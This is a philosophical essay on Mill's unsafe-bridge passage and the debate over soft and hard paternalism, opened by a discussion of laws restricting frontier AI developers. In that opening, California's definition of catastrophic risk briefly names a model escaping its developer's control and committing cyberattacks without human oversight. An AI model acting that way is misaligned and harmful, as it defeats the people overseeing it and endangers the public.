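# Mill's unsafe bridge and the case for restricting frontier AI

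## What Mill says about the unsafe bridge

The unsafe bridge is a short example in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's essay on how far society may control the individual. Someone sees a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. Mill says the onlooker may seize the person and turn him back without any real loss of his liberty. The example is well known because it looks like an exception in an essay that is a classic attack on paternalism, which means interfering with a person without his consent, for his own good.

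The example is appealing in arguments about artificial intelligence because, if a company is about to do something disastrous, it seems right to stop it first and argue afterwards. Some legislators want roughly that kind of power. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills or draft bills in the US Congress would let the federal government block dangerous AI models. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of one of them, the SAFE AI Act, says in a press release that it includes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

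It is much less clear whether Mill's bridge can justify a restriction like that. On the usual reading, his walker does not know about the danger and is the only person it threatens. An AI developer has heard the warnings, and if they are right, most of the people in danger are others. These differences make the example a poor argument for restricting developers, but an equally poor one for leaving them alone, because Mill's respect for people who choose their own risks does not obviously extend to people who choose risks for others.

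Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such systems. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), there is no agreed definition more exact than that. Some definitions compare a model with the best of its day, and others also require that it could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Legislators have preferred a numerical threshold. In the California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York and Illinois use the same figure, while the European Union presumes a "systemic risk" from 10²⁵, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado explains in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The 10²⁶ threshold is already becoming outdated.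 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the models the company released that year fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Catastrophic risk means a chance of death or damage on a very large scale, up to human extinction. California's legal definition sets a much lower threshold. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its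 developer or user. The 50 people need not have any connection to the company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some risks at the frontier are already doing documented harm, and others remain uncertain but could be severe.

### The harm principle and the two maxims

In his first chapter Mill sets out "one very simple principle", that society may use power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. Later writers call this the harm principle. Mill applies it to the pressure of public opinion as well as to legal penalties. A person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for either. Other people may reason or plead with a man who is ruining himself, but they may not force him to stop or make him suffer for carrying on.

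Mill means this for adults. Children, he says, need protection against their own actions as well as against other people. (He also left out what he called "backward states of society", where he thought despotism could be legitimate. That view has aged badly, but nothing in the bridge example depends on it.)

The principle protects conduct that affects only the agent, or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Mill calls such conduct self-regarding. He knows that almost anything a person does eventually affects other people, so he counts only direct effects. A man who spends an evening drinking at home may be worse company the next day, but that alone does not bring his drinking under society's control.

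Mill opens Chapter V of *On Liberty*, "Applications", by restating the principle as two maxims. The first is that people are not accountable to society for conduct that affects only their own interests. Others may only advise, instruct, persuade or, if they choose, avoid them. The second is that people are accountable for conduct that harms the interests of others, and society may punish them, through law or public opinion, if it judges that its protection requires this.

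For Mill, harm to others is necessary to justify interference, but not sufficient. Someone who wins a place in a competitive examination causes loss to those who fail, and society rightly allows this because people are better off on the whole when they can compete without worrying about this sort of damage. Society interferes only when competitors use fraud, treachery or force.

### Crime and accident

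Mill introduces the unsafe bridge while discussing the sale of poison. He argues that selling is a social act, so society may in principle regulate sellers, and that the case for free trade rests on its good results, not on the individual's right to liberty. But a ban on selling a particular thing also restricts the buyer's liberty. One of his examples is poison, which he says "opens a new question" about how far the authorities may invade liberty "for the prevention of crime, or of accident".

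Mill begins with crime. Governments may take precautions against crimes as well as punish them afterwards, though he distrusts the precautions more, since almost any freedom could make some offence easier to commit. Still, an official or a private person who sees someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in before the crime is committed. If people used poison only for murder, it would be right to ban making and selling it. But people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban cannot keep it from murderers without keeping it from everyone else.

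Mill turns to accidents only after this: "Again, it is a proper office of public authority to guard against accidents." He illustrates the point with the bridge in the next sentence.

In Mill's sentences on crime, one person is preparing to hurt another, and the onlooker protects the intended victim. On the bridge, nobody is preparing to hurt anybody, and the onlooker protects the same person he grabs. The sentences on crime, a few lines before the bridge, are therefore much closer to a permission to stop someone from endangering others. Even they fit AI imperfectly, because Mill is discussing crimes that a person is visibly preparing, and a developer who causes a disaster may not have intended one. Mill's general remark about guarding against accidents covers those that harm other people, but the bridge does not illustrate them.

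### The passage, clause by clause

The example itself runs to two sentences, and a good deal hangs on single phrases in them.

Mill allows "either a public officer or any one else" to stop the man trying to cross, so a passer-by has the same permission as a constable. He does not say here that an onlooker must act, although in the first chapter he allows that society may hold people to account for failing to save a life. The onlooker may "seize him and turn him back", which is physical force, but it is brief and used on only one man. Mill mentions no penalty for having tried to cross.

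Mill's bridge "had been ascertained to be unsafe", so somebody had already checked it and the onlooker is not acting on a hunch. It is less clear how dangerous the bridge has to be. People can call a bridge unsafe even if nine out of ten would cross it safely, so Mill might mean only that a hazard certainly exists. But in his next sentence he turns to cases in which "there is not a certainty, but only a danger of mischief", and that contrast works only if he took the fall from the bridge to be certain or close to it. He allows force because the walker does not want to fall, which also suggests he had a near-certain fall in mind, since that reason is much weaker if the walker would probably get across.

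Mill also requires that there be "no time to warn him", which implies that an onlooker who had time to shout a warning should do that instead of using force. Mill never says that the walker doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. Readers infer it, and they seem to be right, because a warning would be no use to a man who already knew, and a man who knew and kept walking might well be willing to fall.

Mill says that seizing the walker involves no "real" infringement of his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the walker "does not desire to fall into the river". By saying "real", Mill half admits that there is an apparent infringement.

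Mill then limits the permission to stop the walker by force, in a sentence that begins "Nevertheless". Where there is "only a danger", no one but the walker can judge whether his motive justifies the risk. A doctor trying to reach a patient and a man who wants a better view of the hills may face the same rotten planks. An onlooker can inspect the planks but cannot tell what the crossing is worth to either of them. So the walker ought to be "only warned of the danger", then left to cross if he chooses. Mill hedges this conclusion slightly with "I conceive", which he did not do for the case of certain collapse.

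In *Mill's Harm Principle*, a short 2023 commentary, Sandra Peart reads this second sentence as governing policy, so that for dangerous goods Mill favors warnings over limits on choice. That seems fair to the text, since he goes on to apply "similar considerations" to poison. Peart also says that Mill worries about officials abusing the power to stop people at bridges. Mill does worry about officials abusing their power, but he says so a few sentences earlier, when discussing the prevention of crime.

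Finally, Mill lists exceptions in a parenthesis. Warning is not enough if the walker is a child, or delirious, or "in some state of excitement or absorption" that keeps him from thinking properly. Mill had already excluded children from the harm principle. The other exceptions cover normally competent adults who are temporarily impaired, and "absorption" could include many people, even a man too deep in thought to hear the warning. Because Mill attaches these exceptions to the case of uncertain danger, they widen the use of force: an onlooker may hold back a delirious man from a bridge that would probably have carried him.

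### Four cases, one of them missing

In the passage, Mill varies how certain the danger is and whether there is time to warn the person. This gives four cases for a competent adult who is thinking clearly.

| | Time to warn | No time to warn |
|---|---|---|
| **The fall is certain** | Warn him (Mill implies this) | Seize him and turn him back |
| **There is only a danger** | Warn him, then let him decide | Mill gives no answer |

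Mill states two of the four cases outright. He allows force when the fall is certain and there is no time to warn, and calls for a warning when the danger is uncertain and there is time to give one. The top left cell follows from his wording, since he allows force only when a warning would come too late. He does not discuss a man who is told that the bridge will certainly collapse and walks on anyway.

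The gap is in the bottom right cell. Suppose that the bridge fails under one walker in five, that this walker appears not to know it, and that he will be on the planks before anyone can explain the danger. Taken literally, Mill's second sentence lets an onlooker shout but not touch him. Mill says there that where there is only a danger, a person in his right mind ought not to be "forcibly prevented" from running it, and he makes no exception for when there is no time to explain.

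But the same sentence assumes that the walker can be warned. Mill rules out force because only the walker can judge whether his motive is worth the risk, and a walker who has never heard of the risk has not made that judgment. Someone who caught him by the arm, told him the risk was one in five, and then let go would still leave the decision to him, as Mill wants. Later philosophers developed this thought into soft paternalism, which allows people to stop someone from harming himself only if his choice is not voluntary and informed, or while they find out whether it is.

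The brief stop is probably the better reading of Mill's reasons, though it can mean interfering with something the walker wants to do. When the fall is certain, Mill can say that the onlooker frustrates no desire of the walker's, because nobody ordinarily wants to drop into a river. But a walker with odds of four to one in his favour may be perfectly happy to cross, and may have known the odds all along. Stopping him for half a minute is a small loss, but the loss grows the longer the onlooker holds his arm. Every bridge has some chance of failing, and Mill gives no figure for how likely the fall must be before a stranger may grab someone, or for how long he may hold on.

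### Labels on poison

After the bridge example, Mill returns to the sale of poisons. He says the law may require sellers to label a drug with a word that makes its danger plain, and that this violates no liberty because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that what he has is poisonous. As with the man crossing the bridge, Mill argues that the interference serves something the person must be presumed to want. The requirement also falls on the seller and leaves the buyer free to take the drug home after reading the label.

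A label also has a practical advantage over a shouted warning because it is prepared in advance. The buyer can read it before he lifts the bottle, so nobody has to choose between grabbing his wrist and letting him drink. A warning sign at the end of the bridge would do the same for the walker. Most of the cases in the right-hand column of the grid would then move to the left, including the awkward one that Mill leaves unanswered.

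Mill gives no argument for his strong claim that a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that a drug is poisonous. People sometimes prefer ignorance, for instance about a diagnosis. It is hard to think of a reason to prefer it about a bottle in one's own cupboard, so the claim is safe in the case he discusses but weaker as a general rule about information.

Mill opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses. Beyond the label, he accepts what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", a record that the law requires people to make at the time in case of a later dispute. The seller might have to enter in a register the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quality and quantity of the poison, and the purpose the buyer gave. If there was no prescription,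 a third person might have to be present. These requirements are aimed at crime, while the label protects the buyer from accidents, and Mill makes the same distinction when he discusses would-be criminals and the man on the bridge. He thought the register would hardly get in the way of honest buyers but would make it much harder to misuse the poison without detection.

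## Why Mill says that stopping the walker takes away no liberty

Mill says that grabbing the walker takes away no real liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the walker has no desire to fall. He could have defended the onlooker more simply by saying that saving the walker's life is worth taking away a little of his liberty.

Mill wanted the stronger claim because of his harm principle. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a recent paper on the principle, points out that its target is compulsion. The onlooker compels the walker for the walker's own good. If this took away any of the liberty that Mill set out to protect, he would have to admit an exception to his rule.

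### What the walker is trying to do and what he wants

In *On Liberty* Mill gives his reason in half a sentence and leaves some of the steps to the reader. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Liberty consists in doing what one desires.
2. So stopping a person from doing something takes away his liberty only if he desires to do it.
3. If nobody stops the walker, he will fall into the river.
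4. He does not desire to fall into the river.
5. Therefore, stopping him takes away none of his liberty.

The weak point in Mill's argument is that falling into the river is only one description of what the walker is about to do. He is also about to step onto the bridge, and he desires to do that, since he is walking towards it on purpose. Mill needs a reason to count the walker's desire not to fall and ignore his desire to take the step.

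The best reason for Mill's claim is that the walker wants to step onto the bridge only to reach the other side alive. If the bridge is certain to collapse, he cannot cross it whether or not anyone stops him. The onlooker therefore takes away only a few steps that would end in the water, which are of no use to the walker.

This argument is good within limits. But it lets the onlooker disregard what a man is visibly trying to do in favour of what he wants underneath, and some of Mill's readers have thought that dangerous.

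### Bosanquet's charge

Bernard Bosanquet, a British philosopher in the tradition of Hegel, argued in *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899) that Mill had contradicted himself. Bosanquet thought Mill was wrong to treat law as the natural enemy of liberty. He says that in two places Mill "recognises a principle wholly at variance with his own". One is the bridge, which Bosanquet calls trivial, and the other is Mill's discussion of slavery. In both, Mill would restrain a man in the name of the man's own liberty, for reasons that concern only that man.

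Bosanquet sees the doctrine of the real will "in germ" here. A person's real will is what he would want if he were informed and consistent, rather than what he is now trying to do. Bosanquet compares Mill's examples with Jean-Jacques Rousseau's notorious remark in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a citizen who refuses to obey the general will shall be "forced to be free". The general will is, roughly, the community's will for the common good. Rousseau thought that each citizen shares in it, so a man who has to obey it is obeying himself.

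Bosanquet believed in the real will himself, so he was not accusing Mill of tyranny. He complained that Mill had relied on the idea twice while basing the rest of the essay on the opposite view.

The charge fits Mill's argument about slavery better than his argument about the bridge. Mill says that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave, because the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". This argument rests on the nature of freedom, so it applies whatever the man wants, even if he knows exactly what he is signing. In the bridge case, Mill appeals to something the walker himself wants. Bosanquet treats the two arguments as one when he says that it is not freedom to be allowed to walk over a bridge that is certain to break.

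Later scholars have defended Mill's verdict on slavery without appealing to a real will. Ten (1980) points out that a slave may come to hate his condition. A court that then enforced the contract would be helping the master harm an unwilling man, which the harm principle already forbids. Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, adds that a society that recognised voluntary slavery could no longer tell which masters were holding slaves against their wishes. These are respectable arguments, but Mill gave a different one.

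Later in the book, Bosanquet extends the idea far beyond Mill's examples of the slave and the bridge, saying that the same contradiction runs through everything people will from moment to moment. To find out what a man really wants, we would have to correct what he wants now by what he wants at all other times, and then adjust the result to fit what other people want. Bosanquet admits that after enough of this, the man would not recognise his own will. The nearest thing we have to this corrected will is the community's habits and institutions. A system of law can therefore express a man's real will even while he resents it, and Bosanquet adds in a footnote that the man's actual assent is in principle unnecessary.

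Officials could abuse this reasoning. A man buying a bottle of gin wants a drink, but on most mornings he also wants to be healthy, and his neighbours want him to be quiet. Officials could correct his desire for a drink to fit these other desires, then say that his real will is to stay sober and that taking the bottle away does nothing against it. They could treat his religion or his choice of wife in the same way. His protests would not count, because they would come only from his uncorrected self. If the bridge example depends on reasoning like this, Mill has given officials an excuse for almost any coercion, even though he wrote the book to limit coercion.

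Bosanquet himself did not want that. He thought that the state could secure only outward behaviour, and that people who try to enforce morality by law usually defeat their own purpose. He even attacked Mill for suggesting that the state might forbid marriage to people who could not show they could support a family. But these limits come from his views about what force can achieve, not from the idea of a real will.

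### What the onlooker corrects

The obvious reply on Mill's behalf is that the onlooker corrects a mistake of fact and leaves the walker's goals alone. The walker wants to get across alive, and he wrongly thinks the planks will hold.

Ten says that interference with someone for his own good must keep "some contact with a person's own preferences and values" and must not be a cover for those of the rescuer or of society. He imagines a walker who condemns his rescue afterwards. Ten thinks the rescue was still justified, so long as nobody knew beforehand that the man would object, but that it would be wrong to interfere with him again. For Bosanquet, the man's objection would matter much less.

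L. T. Hobhouse (1918) gave the fullest early answer to Bosanquet in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State*, during the First World War. He describes making notes on Hegel's theory of freedom in a London garden when German bombers came over, and he blames the raid on the doctrine in the book in front of him. He argues that a man who chooses something that will not satisfy him has made a mistake, but his choice is "for the time being his real will". If the man went through Bosanquet's long process of correction, he would come out of it a different man. Hobhouse imagines a John Jones who learns that his desires are inconsistent and replies, "Consistency be hanged!" Jones may be foolish, but the inconsistent desires are still his.

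Hobhouse also sees that the doctrine sets no limit in principle on what others may compel a man to do, since it holds that compelling him to live well never interferes with his real will. And if the man could not recognise his real will when someone showed it to him, it is hard to believe that any official knows what it is.

The onlooker who stops the walker relies on a wish that the walker already has. If someone tells the walker that the planks are rotten, he will agree at once that he does not want to fall. Unlike John Jones, he doesn't have to become more rational first, or bring his desires into line with his neighbours'.

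But Hobhouse's reply is awkward for Mill too. Hobhouse says that an act "seen with fresh implications is a different act", and that the will to do it is a different will. By that standard, the walker who knows nothing about the planks really does will to step onto the bridge, and the onlooker opposes him. Hobhouse allows that a law against drinking may be justified, but he thinks it absurd to add that the law makes the drinker freer in that very respect. Pulling a man off a bridge is much easier to defend than taking away his drink, but that doesn't show that he loses no freedom.

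Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), separates the two claims more clearly. He accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were not blind or ignorant. He rejects the further claim that they have therefore willed it and are not being coerced. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what a person would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses. Berlin is writing about theories of self-realization, but he warns that people can do the same with the ordinary liberal idea of freedom as being left alone, by saying that the self to be left alone is some inner man with ideal purposes.

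Mill is mostly not guilty of this. The walker actually wants to avoid the river, and Mill never says that the walker has secretly chosen to turn back. We can only predict, though very safely, that he would turn back if he knew about the planks. Still, in saying that there is no "real infringement", Mill comes close to denying that the onlooker has coerced anyone. Berlin is more careful on this point. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced on the Berlin website's page on *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he allows that other goods, such as security, can justify controlling people, but adds, "Still, curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom."

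J. P. Day's *On Liberty and the Real Will* (1970) opens with Mill's bridge and argues, more radically, that "Desire (or Will) is irrelevant to Freedom", as quoted in Richard Bryden's critical reply, *On Taking Liberties with Will* (1975). According to Bryden, Day wanted to answer tyrannical regimes that claim not to diminish liberty because they prevent nobody from doing what he really wants. If Day is right, what people really want makes no difference to their liberty, so both that excuse and Mill's reason for stopping the walker fail.

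Day's thesis has some merit even apart from tyrants. A prisoner who is content in his cell is doing what he desires, but he is not free to leave. And if liberty were doing what one desires, a person could get more of it by wanting less. Berlin describes Stoics and ascetics who try this by giving up their attachment to anything a tyrant could take. If a ruler trained his subjects to do the same, it would be odd to say that he had made them free.

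Bryden shares the worry about tyrants but thinks Day's rebuttal is inadequate. He accuses Day of arguing badly and of treating desire and will as much the same thing. He also thinks a satisfactory account of freedom and wanting requires close attention to the behaviour people describe in those terms.

Mill's readers do not have to go as far as Day. The contented prisoner shows that liberty must be more than doing what one desires, but desire can still affect how serious a loss of liberty is. The onlooker does stop the walker from moving as he chooses, but Mill's point still holds as the more modest claim that the walker loses nothing he cares about.

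The reply about mistakes of fact also needs to be more precise. Bosanquet's strongest point is the ordinary observation that what people demand seldom satisfies them when they get it. A man who marries for money because he expects it to make him happy may be making a mistake of fact about his own future feelings. If onlookers could use force to correct every mistake of fact, they could stop his wedding.

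So the mistake has to be about something outside the person that others can check, such as the state of the planks. Mill's reason, given in a passage from his fourth chapter that Ten quotes, is that the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. A stranger may well know more than the walker about the bridge, but is unlikely to know more about what will make the walker happy.

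### The mountaineer

Mountaineers are a useful test of Mill's reason because they, like the walker, do not want to fall. Suppose a climber knows that one attempt in a hundred at a cliff ends in a fatal fall and, having thought about it, decides to climb. If Mill's stated reason were complete, a park ranger who stopped her would take away none of her liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and she does not desire to fall.

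Mill would not accept this. The climber faces harm that is possible but not certain, so by the rule in Mill's next sentence the ranger should warn her and then let her climb. When Bosanquet makes his charge, he mentions only the bridge that is certain to break, and so leaves out the half of the passage that most strongly contradicts him.

The climber and the walker feel the same way about falling, but they differ in what they lose if someone stops them. A ranger who turned back a hundred such climbers would prevent one death, on average, but also ninety-nine climbs that would have gone as the climbers hoped. An onlooker who turned back a hundred people from a bridge that was certain to collapse would prevent a hundred falls and no crossings, so he would take away nothing that anybody wanted. If the bridge would hold for even ten of them, those ten would lose a crossing, so Mill's argument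 works only if the fall is certain, or very nearly so.

People can want to avoid an outcome and still accept some chance of it without inconsistency, as they do whenever they drive to work. The climber can therefore want to live more than she wants to climb and still choose to climb, though a believer in the real will might argue that a consistent version of her would stay at home.

Ten explains why it would be unwise to let other people weigh our risks for us. We readily believe that the danger is worth it for mountaineers, he says, because we admire them, but we assume that people who drive without seat belts gain very little, though they may find the belt a much bigger nuisance than we do. Officials who tried to work out what people really want would probably permit the risks that they themselves admired.

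But the climber accepted only the ordinary dangers of the cliff. If her rope has a deep cut that she hasn't noticed, and it will certainly break under her weight, she has not agreed to that danger and is in the walker's position. The ranger may then grab her harness for Mill's reason, but he should let go once she has seen the cut.

If the danger has only grown, say because of an overnight rockfall she has not heard about, she is more like the walker on a bridge that fails one time in five. The ranger may well be right to stop her briefly and tell her, but he cannot defend this by saying that she had nothing to lose. He needs a defence that depends on whether her choice is informed.

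Mill's reason also fails if the walker wants to fall. Riley notices that Mill makes no allowance for a suicidal walker and suggests two explanations. Mill may have assumed that anyone who wanted to die must be delirious or otherwise unable to think clearly. Or he may have thought that a desire for death conflicts with self-development, which Riley takes to be the purpose of protecting liberty. The second explanation is very close to Bosanquet's view, because it uses the purpose of liberty to justify overriding what a man actually wants. Nothing in the bridge passage requires it. If a man in his right mind knows that the bridge will collapse and wants to fall, then on Mill's definition the person who seizes him infringes his liberty.

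### How narrow the premise has to be

"He does not desire to fall" is therefore much too broad to give Mill's own verdicts, since it is equally true of every careful climber. Mill needs a narrower premise, roughly that the person does not know a fact about the world that makes his act practically certain to defeat his purpose and bring about a result he already wants to avoid, and that he would treat this fact as decisive if someone told him. This covers the walker on the rotten bridge and the climber with the cut rope, but not the climber who knows her odds or the man buying gin.

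Even in the cases that fit, "no real infringement" is a slight exaggeration. This matters because an onlooker who has taken nothing from the walker has no particular reason to let go of him. Ten more accurately calls the stop a "temporary restriction of his freedom" that the walker's ignorance justifies. If ignorance is the justification, the onlooker has to let go as soon as the walker understands the danger.

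## Soft paternalism and the uninformed walker

Philosophers now call the view that the walker's ignorance justifies the stop a form of soft paternalism. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014), a political philosophy blog, describes the bridge as probably the most famous example of soft paternalism. The writer opposes hard paternalism and defends motorcyclists who prefer to ride without a helmet, but accepts soft paternalism in principle and suspects that the reader does too.

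Mill used none of these terms. Szerletics notes in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* that he never used the word "paternalism". According to Grill's encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (2012), the word became common only in the late nineteenth century, when people mostly applied it to kings, factory owners and slave owners who claimed to look after those beneath them.

### How the bridge became the standard example

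Grill traces the modern debate to a British committee's 1957 recommendation to decriminalize private homosexual acts between consenting adults. The judge Patrick Devlin objected that such acts damage society's moral fabric. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart supported the committee and rejected the enforcement of morals, but he defended some paternalism. He thought Mill had been too optimistic about how well people judge their own interests and act on them.

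The American philosopher Joel Feinberg then tried to work out how much paternalism a liberal could accept. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he called its blunt form "a preposterous doctrine" because adults whom the state treats as children will in time become like children. But some paternalistic rules seemed reasonable to him, even necessary. The bridge illustrates this, since people who dislike paternalism would still grab the walker. Jessica Begon writes in her survey *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that cases like this led Feinberg to his moderate position.

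Soft paternalism allows people to interfere with a choice only if it is not voluntary and informed, or while they find out whether it is. Hard paternalism sometimes allows them to override even a voluntary and informed choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates the difference with a walker who speaks only Japanese, so the onlooker cannot warn him that the bridge is unsafe. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows. If he does know and wants to kill himself, the soft paternalist has to let him go, while a hard paternalist may keep hold of him.

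The terms "weak" and "strong" paternalism have two meanings. Feinberg first used them for what he later called "soft" and "hard" paternalism, and Ten uses them in that original sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, a weak paternalist interferes with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, and a strong paternalist also interferes with ends he thinks mistaken. A weak paternalist may restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but only a strong paternalist may restrain one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

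Weak and soft paternalism both permit an onlooker to stop the uninformed walker, but they can differ in other cases. A driver may know the accident figures, care more about safety than convenience, and still leave his seat belt undone. A weak paternalist, in the encyclopedia's sense, may make him wear it because leaving it undone defeats his own purpose. A soft paternalist must first show that the choice was not voluntary enough, which may be difficult if the driver knew what he was doing.

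### Feinberg's standard

Under Feinberg's 1971 formula, which Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) quotes, the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary". It may also intervene temporarily when necessary to establish whether the conduct is voluntary.

Feinberg developed soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986), one volume of his work on the limits of the criminal law. Arneson's critical essay *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) sets out what can make a choice less than fully voluntary. The person may be coerced, wrong about a fact that matters, too upset to think clearly, reasoning badly, or not thinking carefully. Hardly any choice is free of all these faults, so Feinberg requires only that it be "voluntary enough". He requires more voluntariness when the harm is graver, more likely or harder to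 undo.

Feinberg's reason is that a nonvoluntary choice does not really belong to the person who makes it. A man who shakes white poison over his dinner, believing it to be salt, has not chosen to poison himself. Feinberg calls such choices "no less foreign to him" than other people's choices, so protecting him from them resembles protecting him from someone else.

A choice can be voluntary without being sensible, however. Feinberg notes that perfectly rational people can have desires that other perfectly rational people find unreasonable. When a man steps in front of a truck, we naturally assume that he does not know what he is doing, but Grill says we should keep that assumption only if a closer look at the man himself supports it. If we go on calling his act involuntary only because it is so destructive, we are imposing our own standards on him.

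The second part of Feinberg's formula justifies briefly stopping the walker in the case Mill leaves open, where the bridge fails under, say, one walker in five and nobody has time to warn him. The onlooker needs only a reasonable doubt about whether the walker knows the bridge is unsafe, and a risk serious enough to justify delaying him for half a minute. He does not have to show that the walker would rather turn back, or that the crossing isn't worth the risk.

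Mill never says how long the onlooker may hold the walker, but Feinberg's rule also suggests that the onlooker may do so for as long as it takes to find out what the walker knows and explain the danger. This takes seconds if they share a language, but it might take an hour with the Japanese speaker if the nearest interpreter is in the next town, and an hour is no longer a trivial loss of liberty. The onlooker would do better to point at the rotten planks or drop a stone through them.

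The rule is harder to apply to a man who hears that the bridge will certainly collapse and walks on. In theory, a soft paternalist lets him go if he understands the danger and chooses voluntarily. But since death is as grave and irreversible as harm can be, Feinberg's standard requires his choice to be highly voluntary. Grill observes that the requirements for giving up one's life might be so strict that in practice nobody could be sure a person had met them. The temporary stop would then never end, and the soft paternalist would treat the man just as a hard paternalist would.

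It is uncertain whether Mill would have agreed with Feinberg. In 1980 Arneson said that Feinberg's formula very severely hedges the absolute ban on paternalism that Mill meant to assert. Szerletics calls "orthodox" the reading that Mill rejects paternalism except towards people who cannot decide for themselves, but doubts that it fits everything Mill wrote. It fits the bridge passage well, since Mill allows force there against people who are delirious or too absorbed to think. But Feinberg goes beyond Mill's words when he lets an onlooker restrain a clear-headed adult who might fall but is not certain to.

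### A defect in the decision

Ten explains soft paternalism in a chapter available on The Victorian Web as *Weak Paternalism*. He separates two aspects of what a person does. The "decision-aspect" is whether something has impaired the person's decision, and the "consequence-aspect" is the harm that the act will do him. Soft paternalism requires both an impaired decision and a harmful result, while hard paternalism requires only the harm. A soft paternalist therefore would not stop a man who knowingly crosses a dangerous bridge, because his decision is unimpaired, or a man who wanders in a daze across a sound one, because he will come to no harm.

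Ten describes several kinds of defect. A person may not know what an act will lead to, like a patient who takes a medicine without knowing its side effects. He may know the consequences but be addicted, or too distressed to weigh them. Or someone may have put undue pressure on him. Ten mentions an air hostess who had broken her company's rules and agreed in writing to let her manager cane her, because otherwise she would have lost her flying pay. A court convicted the manager of assault despite her consent. Ten admits that no sharp line divides undue influence from ordinary economic pressure.

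Mill's bridge example makes soft paternalism look milder than it sometimes is. The walker doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, and someone can tell him in one sentence. Grief and addiction can also impair a person's choices, but they take much longer to overcome, so a rule that permits restraint until the impairment ends might permit it for weeks or months.

Ten expects that people whose decisions were badly impaired will usually be glad afterwards that somebody stopped them, but he doesn't base the justification for stopping them on their gratitude. He can therefore defend rescuing a walker who later condemns the rescue, but not restraining him further once the walker knows about the danger and still objects.

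William Talbott gives the person's later opinion a much larger role. In *The Most Reliable Judgment Standard for Soft Legal Paternalism* (2010), he would allow the law to interfere if it is reasonable to believe that the person will, or would, come to endorse the interference unequivocally. Feinberg could not accept this. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. Their choice is voluntary enough now, so their likely regret gives a soft paternalist like Feinberg no reason to stop them.

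The walker's objection ends the restraint only if he understands what he is objecting to, since a delirious man may also insist that he is fine. But people can abuse this condition by treating the objection itself as a symptom. Mill complained in an 1858 newspaper article, which Szerletics quotes, that people took asylum inmates' "passionate protests against injustice" for delusions. So the onlooker needs a test of understanding that the walker can pass without agreeing with him, such as asking the walker to say what is wrong with the bridge.

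### What soft paternalism requires

Taken together, Feinberg's standard and Ten's distinction put three requirements on anyone who restrains a person in this way:

1. The person he restrains is the person he protects.
2. There is a defect in that person's choice, or good reason to suspect one, apart from the harm the choice will do.
3. The restraint ends when the defect is cured, or when it turns out that there was none.

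It is easy to forget the requirement that the same person be restrained and protected, because discussions of paternalism usually take it for granted. Feinberg says in a note that his own argument presupposes a line between conduct that mainly affects the agent and conduct that mainly affects others. Without that line, he says, there would be no interesting problem of paternalism, since one could defend every such restriction as a protection for other people. (Impure paternalism, which restricts sellers in order to protect willing buyers, is a complication.)

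Laws have trouble with the other two requirements because they apply to everybody. Feinberg discusses a law that makes people wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Without it, some hikers would wear dull colours without thinking of the danger. On his argument, the law exists to protect these hikers, and restricting those who would knowingly take the risk is only a by-product. He also counts the cost to public hospitals and the distress of hunters who shoot someone by accident.

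Arneson suspects that Feinberg is defending his position regardless of the arguments. He imagines a place where everybody knows the danger, insurance covers the hospital bills, the hunters feel no guilt, and some young people go out in dull clothes for the thrill. Arneson still thinks the law requiring hikers to wear red is sensible there, so he concludes that it was hard paternalism all along. A committed soft paternalist could reply that such a place should repeal the law. But even in Feinberg's original version, the law differs greatly from Mill's bridge case. The onlooker lets go of a walker who already knows the danger, whereas the law makes hikers wear red every autumn even if they can explain the risk to the warden.

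### How voluntary is voluntary enough

Voluntariness comes in degrees, so soft paternalists have to say how much is enough. Szerletics doubts that anyone can set this threshold objectively. He thinks asking whether the person is autonomous would not help, because the same person may be autonomous on one philosopher's account and not on another's. The test in English law is whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision, but people have these abilities to different degrees too. Begon adds that whoever sets the threshold may already mistrust certain groups, and so be too quick to assume that their choices are not voluntary.

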